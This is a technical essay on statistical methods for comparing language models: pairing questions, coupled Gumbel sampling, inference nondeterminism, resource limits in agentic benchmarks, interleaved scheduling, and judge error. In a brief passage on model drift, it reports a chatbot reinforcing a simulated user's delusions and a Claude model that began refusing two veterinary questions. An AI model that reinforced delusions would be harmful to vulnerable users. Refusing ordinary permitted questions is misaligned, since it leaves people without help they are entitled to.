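$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest gap worth detecting, $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a model's answers to a single question, and $K$ is the number of times the model answers each question. The squared bracket is about 7.85 for an 80 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The term $\omega^2$ measures what the previous section called an interaction, in which some questions are harder for one model than for the other. Miller's example assumes expected scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.5, no answer noise and a target gap of 3 points. Miller calculates that this requires 969 questions, but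 mistakenly uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$. The variance formula gives 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

### Question noise and answer noise

To find out how much pairing helps in practice, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang splits the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A\mid x]\big)}_{\text{question noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A\mid x]\big)}_{\text{answer noise}},$$

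where $x$ is the question. Question noise comes from the choice of questions, and answer noise from the chance involved in generating an answer. Asking each question many times and averaging the scores reduces answer noise as far as anyone cares to pay for. It does nothing about question noise, because another set of equally good questions might still have suited the other model better.

On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these figures for typical models that solve about half of them:

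| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap that passes the usual 5 per cent test |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone helps little because each leaves in place the noise that the other reduces. Using both makes it possible to detect gaps about a third to a fifth as large.

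In most of Wang's comparisons, the answer noise left after pairing was larger than the question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was usually less than half the standard error from answers. The gap was wider in a comparison of two training runs that had started from the same model. On 500 software repair tasks, the standard error from questions was about one-sixth of that from answers, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter.

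Wang also found a rule of thumb that holds across many tests when each model answers every question once:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) \approx \mathrm{Var}(A).$$

Without pairing, the variance of the difference between two similar models would be twice $\mathrm{Var}(A)$. Sharing the questions therefore removes about half of this variance, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, and reduces the standard error by only 29 per cent.

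A simple statistical model explains why the cancellation stops there. Suppose both models have the same chance $u$ of solving any given question, and $u$ varies between questions according to a $\mathrm{Beta}(p,1-p)$ distribution, where $p$ is the average score. Under this distribution, which Wang found fits real results well, most questions are either very easy or very hard. Each model's variance is $p(1-p)$, half of it from the questions and half from the answers. The question halves cancel because the two models find every question equally hard, but the answer halves remain and add up to $p(1-p)$. So even if two models are equally able on every question, the difference between their scores still has half of the unpaired variance.

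The rule fails on multiple-choice tests where the models do little better than guessing. Wang found that noise on those tests was close to the level expected from independent answers. All of the data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the rule may not carry over to essays or conversations.

Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, reduces answer noise but can increase question noise, which averaging can't reduce. On a test of code understanding, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it was question noise at the lower setting. Miller shows how this happens with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature the model always picks the most probable word, so it is certain to answer correctly if its chance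 was above one half and certain to fail if it was below. The variance between questions therefore triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also changes the model's behaviour, so the experiment no longer measures the model that people use.

Averaging many answers can also make a trivial difference look important. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61 per cent chance. With enough answers per question, the one-point gap becomes statistically certain. But if each model answered by majority vote over many attempts, both would get all 100 right.

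### Several models and related questions

Developers often compare a whole table of models, which creates more chances for a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that all the models share, and leftover noise. With two models, this reproduces the paired test. Four equally good models give six pairs to test, and in simulations at least one pair showed a "significant" difference 19 per cent of the time, although each test had only a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, lowered the 19 per cent to 4 per cent.

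Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their scores ranged from 24 to 29 per cent. Pairing lowered the typical standard error of the gap between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 gaps passed an uncorrected test either way. Only three of those five still passed after the correction, and one of the three did so under only one of two reasonable procedures. Under the other, its p-value was 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

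Questions that come in related groups need a separate correction. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may miss every question about it, so the test provides far less evidence than 9,622 independent questions would. Miller corrects for this by adding the covariances between questions in the same group to the variance. This raised the standard error of one model's DROP score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. In a paired comparison, the analyst applies the correction to the differences between the models' scores, so a passage adds to the error only if it confuses one model more than the other.

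### Coupled generation

Pairing leaves the answer noise in place, and averaging requires more answers to reduce it. *Coupled generation* cancels part of it by having two models use the same random numbers to draw their words. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) worked out the method for comparing language models. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the two models go through the following steps for each token.

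1. Each model reads the question and its own text so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary and converts it into $g=-\ln(-\ln u)$, which statisticians call Gumbel noise. Both models receive the same values.
3. Each model adds the noise to the logarithm of its own probabilities and writes the token with the highest total.
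4. The software draws new noise for the next position, and the process repeats.

This way of choosing tokens is called the Gumbel-max trick. It picks each token with exactly its assigned probability, so each model's output, taken alone, follows the same distribution as it would with private random numbers. The trick is useful here because it separates the randomness from the model. As *Gumbel Machine* (2026) explains, the software can store the noise and replay it after something else has changed.

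Take two models that are about to name the capital of Australia, and one draw of the noise:

| Token | Shared noise | Model A's probability | Model A's total | Model B's probability | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.37 | 60% | **−0.14** | 50% | −0.33 |
| Sydney | 1.03 | 30% | −0.17 | 40% | **0.11** |
| Melbourne | −0.48 | 10% | −2.78 | 10% | −2.78 |

The shared noise favours Sydney enough that model B gives the wrong answer, while model A still narrowly gives the right one. Over many draws, the two models would write the same city 89 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent if each used its own random numbers. When their answers do differ, the cause is the difference between their probabilities, which is what the experimenter wants to measure.

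The gain follows from the variance formula, this time applied to repeated answers to a single question. The two scores are independent and have zero covariance when the models use separate random numbers, but sharing the numbers reduces the variance of the difference by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the models choose the right one 60 and 70 per cent of the time. Independent draws give a variance of $0.24+0.21=0.45$. With shared draws, the weaker model is never right when the stronger one is wrong, so they differ only 10 per cent of the time and the variance is $0.10-0.01=0.09$, a fifth as much.

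Simulation experts have used the same random numbers to compare alternatives since at least 1953. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) notes that the benefit depends on the covariance this creates between the two systems' results. A negative covariance would make the comparison noisier. Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that the covariance is positive for questions with two possible one-token answers, and for questions with more than two if the models are similar enough.

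They tested the method on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. On its college computer science questions, comparing two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took 40 per cent fewer samples under coupling to estimate the gap with the same accuracy. For very similar models the reduction reached 75 per cent, which is equivalent to halving the standard error with the same number of samples. Between very different models the correlation was practically zero, and coupling saved practically no samples.

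Coupling is more useful when the model has to write out its answer than when it answers multiple-choice questions. If the whole answer is one letter, the experimenter can read the probability of the correct letter from the model, as Miller recommends, which removes the answer noise without coupling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report similar results on grade-school mathematics and programming problems, where that method isn't available.

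The models must also share a vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a particular token. Models from different companies usually divide text differently. One may treat "Canberra" as a single token and the other as two, so their random numbers can't be matched. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to write letter by letter, but the known methods are approximate and might change the models' relative performance. The experimenter also needs access to the models' probabilities, which companies often don't provide for commercial models. The method therefore suits a developer comparing versions of its own model much better than it suits an outsider comparing two rivals.

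### How coupling can reverse a ranking

Coupling does not change either model's average score, because that score depends only on how the model itself behaves. It therefore does not change the expected value of $A-B$, which is the expected value of $A$ minus that of $B$. It can change the *win rate*, the share of head-to-head contests in which one model's answer beats the other's, because the win rate depends on which answers are paired.

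Corvelo Benz and colleagues show the consequence with three models and two questions. Each question has a good answer and a bad one, and a model wins when it gives the good answer and its opponent gives the bad one. These are the chances of a good answer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Second question | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.695 |

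With independent draws, a model with chance $p$ beats one with chance $q$ in $p(1-q)$ of their contests. On the first question, model 3 beats model 1 with probability $0.5\times0.6=0.30$ and loses to it with probability $0.4\times0.5=0.20$. Under coupling the better model wins with probability $p-q$ and the worse one never does, so model 3 wins 0.10 of the time and otherwise they tie. Averaging over both questions and both opponents gives these win rates:

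| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.1545 | 0.1568 | 0.1623 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Coupled draws | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 | 1, 3, 2 |

Model 1 goes from last place to first. Most of the wins under independent draws come from the first question, where every model's result is close to a coin toss. These lucky wins do not balance out in the ranking, because a win rate treats losses and ties the same. Subtracting each model's loss rate from its win rate gives +0.0075 for model 1, 0 for model 3 and −0.0075 for model 2, with or without coupling. This is also the order of their average scores. When answers are simply good or bad, counting a tie as half a win would therefore remove the disagreement.

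The effect was smaller with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave 500 questions from a public chatbot site to six Llama models and had a stronger model choose between their answers. With independent draws, an 8-billion-parameter model shared first place with a compressed copy of itself, at win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With coupled draws, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the original model alone ranked first. Benz and colleagues take such cases as a sign that some apparent advantages in existing rankings are due to chance. But people who use two chatbots get independent draws, so the ordinary win rate still describes how often they would prefer one chatbot's answer to the other's.

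### After the texts diverge

Two coupled texts stay the same only until the models choose different tokens, whereas Fizeau's beams followed the same route until they met again. After that, each model continues from its own text. Even two identical models would have different probabilities for the next word if one had just written "Sydney" and the other "Canberra". The shared random draws are then applied to different probabilities, so the scores become less correlated.

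How soon this happens depends on the length of the answer. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, proved that two texts coupled by Gumbel noise remain identical for $L$ tokens with a probability of at least

$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\right)^{L},$$

provided that, as long as the texts agree, the two sets of probabilities never differ by more than $\epsilon$. This difference, the *total variation distance*, is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one set into the other. In the example of the Australian capital it is 10 per cent. If it is 1 per cent at every token, the formula guarantees identical texts 82 per cent of the time over 10 tokens, but only 14 per cent of the time over 100.

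Other ways of sharing random numbers can do better or much worse. The best possible method, *maximal coupling*, makes the models agree with probability $1-\epsilon$ at each token, but the software has to compare both sets of probabilities before it draws anything. In the Australian example, maximal coupling would produce agreement 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for Gumbel noise. A cruder method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token on which a single shared random number falls. A small change near the start of the line shifts every boundary after it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, found that at a distance of 0.18 this method produced agreement 41 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for maximal coupling. Those figures come from artificial sets of 32 tokens, and the 41 per cent depends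 heavily on vocabulary size. At the same distance, the formula for Gumbel noise guarantees at least 69 per cent.

Long answers can separate even with maximal coupling at each token. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, tested this coupling on a single model with two rules for excluding unlikely tokens. On 200 mathematics problems, 73 per cent of the pairs had separated within 256 tokens and 93.5 per cent within 1,024. Coupling still reduced the variance of the difference in scores by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8, compared with sharing only the questions. Pairs that never separate have a score difference of zero, and those that separate late share much of their reasoning.

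Some tests have too few questions for this to be enough. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a one-point difference between two such rules would take 8 to 32 answers per question on three common tests, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a short mathematics competition. If question noise is at the high end of their estimate, no number of answers per question would be enough for AIME.

Another approach is to couple whole answers. The software takes an answer from the first model and calculates how likely the second model would have been to write the same text. If the second model is at least as likely to write it, the answer is used for both. If the second model is only half as likely, the software reuses the answer half of the time, and otherwise draws a new one for the second model from the answers it is more likely to write than the first model is. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in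 *Scoring What Matters*, tried this on a small Qwen model at successive stages of training. Sharing random numbers token by token reduced the standard error to between 0.83 and 0.88 times that of independent answers, and coupling whole answers reduced it to between 0.72 and 0.77 times.

Identical answers also need no scoring, since their scores would cancel. This saves money when a person or a paid model does the scoring, but the saving shrinks as the versions become more different. Zhang and colleagues could skip scoring 60 to 80 per cent of the distinct answers when they compared the original model with the version after 10 training steps, but only 6 or 7 per cent after 250 steps.

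### Why fixing the seed is not enough

Computers produce random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. PyTorch, a widely used software library, samples in a way equivalent to the Gumbel-max trick, so coupling two models can be as simple as giving both the same seed. Wang warns that a fixed seed is a brittle way to control noise, because it reproduces an answer only on exactly the same model. Comparing two models this way raises three more problems.

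If the experimenter uses one seed for the whole test, every question receives the same random numbers, and noise that favours the letter B pushes many answers towards B. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports this effect for a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. When all the questions shared one seed, the shares of A, B, C and D varied from run to run with nearly 12 times the variance expected by chance, compared with 1.03 times when the draws were independent. The usual standard error assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, so the random numbers should be the same for both models but different for every question.

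A single seed also assigns random numbers to tokens in order, so if one model writes an extra word, everything it writes afterwards uses numbers meant for a different place in the text. Surio and colleagues met this problem when training AI agents that search for information over several turns. They wanted to know how an episode would have ended if the agent had made a different choice at one point but had the same random draws afterwards. They labelled each draw with its episode, turn, line and position within the line, so that two texts of different lengths use the same draws again from the start of the next line or turn. This added about 2 per cent to text generation time. Compared with independent draws, it reduced the share of decisions that the training credited in the wrong direction from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent.

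The remaining problem is in the arithmetic, and it appears even when no random numbers are involved. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature. The responses should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

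Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how it divides up the sums, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab found that this causes the variation many engineers had blamed on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The differences usually don't change the chosen token, but when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can decide between them, and the texts differ from that point on.

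In a coupled comparison, server load can disturb the two models unequally and make their texts diverge for reasons unrelated to the models. Surio and colleagues point out that this imperfect coupling makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because each text is still a valid draw from its own model.

The remedy is to make the server add numbers in the same order for every batch size. This change made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, but it also slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Later that year, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent for SGLang, another serving program. SGLang's repeatable mode also let users set a seed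 for each request and generated the Gumbel noise from that seed, so answers were repeatable above zero temperature too. At its release, the mode did not support models that send each token through only some of their parts, as many of the largest models do.

Even these programs guarantee the same text only on the same graphics processor and software version. Mahale notes that changing either can change the rounding.

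## Running both systems on the same machines at the same time

Running a model on a different processor may change a few words of its answer. The computer matters much more when the model works as an agent, because the agent uses the computer to do the task. The agent writes programs, installs software, runs tests and tries again, sometimes for hours. If the computer runs out of memory halfway through, the agent fails even if its plan was good.

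Each task usually runs in a *container*, a sealed-off share of a larger computer, with its own files. The *guaranteed allocation* is the memory and processing power reserved for the container. The *kill limit* is the amount at which the computer shuts the container down. If an experimenter sets both to 4 gigabytes of memory, a momentary rise in use to 4.1 ends the run. If the limit is 12 instead, the run continues.

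### Anthropic's experiment with six resource settings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The test has 89 tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. As many as 6 per cent of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, traces the mismatch to the resource limit at which a container is killed. Anthropic had used each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed amount and this limit, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

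Anthropic then ran one Claude model, with one harness, on the same tasks at six settings. The strictest enforced the recommended amounts exactly, and the loosest had no limit.

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

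Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but did not reliably raise the score. Most of the agents that crashed at the strictest setting would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4. Prevented crashes could account for less than half of that rise, even if every one had become a success. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

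The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need less memory. It gave no margin of error for the figure.

### When identical machines favour one model

The 6 points are a change in one model's score, so sharing a machine would cancel them only if the second model's score rose by the same amount. Anthropic repeated the experiment with other Claude models and found gains of different sizes, so part of the effect would not cancel. It had not rigorously tested other companies' models.

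One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, shows how such an interaction arises. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works if the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python, which takes far less memory.

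Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 are like this one, and that two models do equally well on the rest. The frugal model leads by 10 points under a tight limit and ties under a generous one, even though both models have identical machines each time. Both results are correct, but the tight limit makes frugality part of the test.

Crashes from brief memory spikes are a disturbance that an experimenter can remove by raising the memory limit. But a limit that determines which methods can succeed is part of the task, and it can favor one model even when it is the same for both. In the May 2026 revision of Terminal-Bench, eight tasks were found to have too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

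### Calibrating the limits

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allocation of resources and a higher limit at which the task is killed, with the gap between them chosen so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount, which removed about two-thirds of the errors. Other tests will need different multiples, so Anthropic wants testers to publish the one they used.

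"Within noise" is a weak requirement when the noise is large. A gain of about 2 points with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of more than 2 points, so Anthropic's data are also consistent with a true gain of 5 points. A tester should first decide how large a difference would matter and then run enough trials to rule it out. The calibration should also include both models being compared, since a resource band that suits a model with low resource use may be too tight for the other.

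The Terminal-Bench team adopted the method for version 4.0, released in August 2026. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the test's reviewers, reports that some tasks in the previous version had failed because the resource limits were too low for the work. The new version provides more processing power and memory and gives every task the same eight-hour time limit. This goes further than Anthropic's proposal, which kept resources somewhat constrained, so version 4.0 rewards models less for using few resources.

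The strongest models rarely or never reached the eight-hour limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Version 4.0 also requires every model to run again after a change to the tasks or their resources. If only the scoring changes, existing runs are regraded, and a change to the documentation requires neither. For a separate series of challenges, announced in June 2026, Terminal-Bench set no limits on hardware or time. This removes the kill limit, but it also moves the computer from the shared path into the arm, because a team with a bigger machine can let its agent do more.

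### Sharing a machine at the same moment

Two containers with identical settings can still run at different speeds, because customers of a cloud service share hardware. In *Duet Benchmarking*, Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020) addressed this with a method that closely resembles Fizeau's. To compare the speed of two programs, they ran both at once on one rented machine, each on its own virtual core, and started every measurement together. They then divided one program's time by the other's. If another customer's workload makes both programs take 20 per cent longer, the ratio does not change.

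Bulej and colleagues tested this method by comparing programs with themselves. Its confidence intervals were on average 5 times narrower than those from separate runs in random order for one group of programs, and 37 times narrower for another. When they shuffled the data so that each ratio compared times from different moments, the gain almost vanished, so it had come from taking both measurements at the same time.

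The method may not help if one program depends mainly on the processor and the other on the disk, because a neighbour's activity may not slow both equally. The two programs also interfere with each other. When the shorter one finishes, the longer one speeds up because it has the machine to itself, so in an extreme case a program that takes twice as long would seem to take only 1.3 times as long. Restarting the shorter program until the longer one finishes solves this. Two AI agents on one machine could also compete for memory, so each would need its own guaranteed allocation.

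### Changes from hour to hour and month to month

The model itself often runs outside the agent's container, on its company's servers, which the experimenter does not control. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day and suspected that the servers' response time was the cause, though it did not measure the variation. A slow reply uses up part of an agent's time limit. In a five-day test of GPT-4.1, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable results.

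Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, reported that the quality of answers also varies in daily and weekly cycles. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months, and estimated that these cycles accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the ten-answer averages. Their own figures make this doubtful. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 even if the model never changed. The variance implied by their results is about 0.0069, which leaves little variance for cycles to explain. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so about four would be expected to pass by chance, and six passed. Their advice to spread measurements over a full week is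 still sensible, because models and servers change in other ways.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two such changes. In *version drift*, a company keeps the model but delivers it differently, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the company replaces or removes the model behind the name. Either way, the user sends requests to the same name, and the responses do not reveal the change.

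An early study shows how this can affect a comparison. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime.

| | March 2023 version | June 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Someone who tested the June version of GPT-3.5 and looked up GPT-4's score from March would put GPT-4 ahead by 8 points. But the June version of GPT-4 scored 25 points below the June version of GPT-3.5. It had stopped writing out its reasoning and called almost every number composite, which was correct for half of them. For comparison, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed only 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time.

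*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent case, from a study of how chatbots respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same model name and with the same 14 opening prompts, the ratio was roughly reversed. A different team had run the August test, but ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI's documentation describes the name as a pointer to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses.

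Choosing a fixed version helps only partly. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model with such a name behaved differently in June and August. One component of its measured bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions.

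Server faults can also affect the output of a fixed model version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. The error affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so repeating a test straight away might only have repeated the fault. On Google's cloud service, the error affected fewer than one request in 250,000. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day.

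The harness, meaning the software around the model, changes too. In spring 2026 users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three harness changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached different users on its own schedule. The tasks can also change. Nine of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 relied on outside material that changed after the team built the test.

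The time between tests can affect results almost as much as the choice of model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' ratings over several weeks. For four of the set-ups, ratings given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while ratings from different chatbots on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Some of the change over time is ordinary variation between runs, and some may reflect the news, since the chatbots could search the web in the weeks before an election.

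### A schedule for interleaved runs

When an experimenter compares a new model with an old baseline score, the measured gap includes the effect of everything that changed between the two tests. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one avoids this if the experimenter interleaves their runs.

Abedi and Brecht, in *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, showed how much the order of trials can affect a comparison. They took a month of hourly speed measurements from Amazon's cloud and labelled them as if they came from two systems, A and B. When 20 A's were followed by 20 B's, the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap in 4 to 15 per cent of comparisons for 12 of the 14 sets of data. With independent errors, that should happen less than 1 per cent of the time. In the worst case, one system appeared to be 38 per cent faster than the other,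 although the two were the same.

Strict alternation (ABAB) mostly solved the problem but failed in one data set, where every second measurement tended to be slower for a while. Tossing a coin for the order within each pair, the same precaution Fisher wanted for strips of wheat, removed the false differences in the plotted examples.

For two agents on a test of 89 tasks, a schedule could work as follows:

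1. Choose fixed versions of both models, the harness and all outside software, and record them along with the dates. Calibrate the resource limits with both models.
2. Plan eight rounds, each starting 27 hours after the last, so that they begin at eight different times of day and span more than a week.
3. Shuffle the tasks at the start of each round. For each task, start both models together in fresh containers on two machines of the same type, and toss a coin to decide which model gets which machine.
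4. If an infrastructure fault ends one model's run, repeat the task with both. Repeating only the failed run would give that model a later and perhaps quieter server. A crash caused by the agent's own use of memory counts as a failure.
5. Subtract the scores within each pair, average the differences for each round, and compare the rounds.

The first few pairs might look like this:

| Round | Start | Task | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
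|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | 41 | B | A |
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | 7 | A | B |
| 2 | Tuesday 12:00 | 63 | A | B |
| 2 | Tuesday 12:00 | 12 | A | B |

If the two models come from different companies, a fault on one company's servers still affects only one arm of the comparison. Spreading the rounds over a week limits the effect of any one fault, and the experimenter can investigate rounds with an unusual gap between the models.

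Eight rounds may still be too few. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, in which a model's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With that much variation, eight rounds would reduce the standard error of the gap between the two systems to about 0.75 points. With only 89 tasks of similar variability, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, so the 1,424 runs in this schedule could not reliably detect a 3-point lead.

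## Using the same judge and the same people for both systems

Once two models have worked through the same tasks on the same machines, the results have to be scored. A program can check whether repaired software passes its tests, but medical advice or an essay needs a judge, and in large tests the judge is usually another language model. These judges make mistakes, and the newest models may be more capable than any available judge.

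In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan argues that a flawed judge can still be used to make a comparison. Kaplan wanted to know whether further training had changed a model's behaviour, and for that the judge only has to treat the versions before and after training the same way. As long as its blind spots and biases stay the same, Kaplan writes, "they cancel in the comparison".

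### What a judge's errors do to a gap

Suppose the judge labels each answer good or bad, and a share $p$ of a model's answers really are bad. The judge catches a share $s$ of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones. It then reports this share as bad:

$$m = s\,p + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the measured gap between them is

$$m_A - m_B = (s-f)(p_A-p_B).$$

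The $f$ at the front cancels, but the factor $s-f$ stays. A judge whose errors are constant therefore shrinks the gap.

In Kaplan's study, the judge read medical answers already known to be correct or harmful. It labelled all the correct ones safe but caught only 77 per cent of the harmful ones, which gives realistic values of $s=0.77$ and $f=0$. The table shows this judge and three others applied to a model that gives bad answers 60 per cent of the time and another that gives them 20 per cent of the time.

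| Judge | $s$ | $f$ | Model A reads | Model B reads | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Kaplan's medical judge | 0.77 | 0 | 46% | 15% | 31 points |
| The same, but flagging a tenth of good answers | 0.77 | 0.10 | 50% | 23% | 27 points |
| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Kaplan's judge misses 14 points of model A's bad answers but only 5 points of model B's, because model A has more of them to miss. This error grows with the quantity being measured, unlike the effect of a warm patch in Fizeau's tube.

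As evidence that the errors cancel, Kaplan notes that two samples of the same model showed no difference. But the formula gives zero whenever $p_A=p_B$, whatever the values of $s$ and $f$, so a judge that answered at random would also pass. The test shows that the judge doesn't create a gap between identical arms, but not how much of a real gap it would report.

The shrinkage does little harm for Kaplan's main purpose, because a gap of zero stays at zero and the two models stay in the right order as long as $s$ is larger than $f$. But it makes a real gap harder to detect. If the answers from the two models in the table were sampled separately, Kaplan would need about 60 per cent more answers with the medical judge than with a perfect one to reach the same statistical certainty.

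To find the true gap, an experimenter can divide the measured gap by $s-f$, but must know both $s$ and $f$. Kaplan's 77 per cent comes from 200 questions, so it is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and a measured gap of 31 points could mean a true gap of 37 to 43. The known answers also came from a published set of training data. If the tested models make subtler mistakes than the ones in that set, the judge catches fewer of them and the correction is too small.

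### Judges that favour one arm

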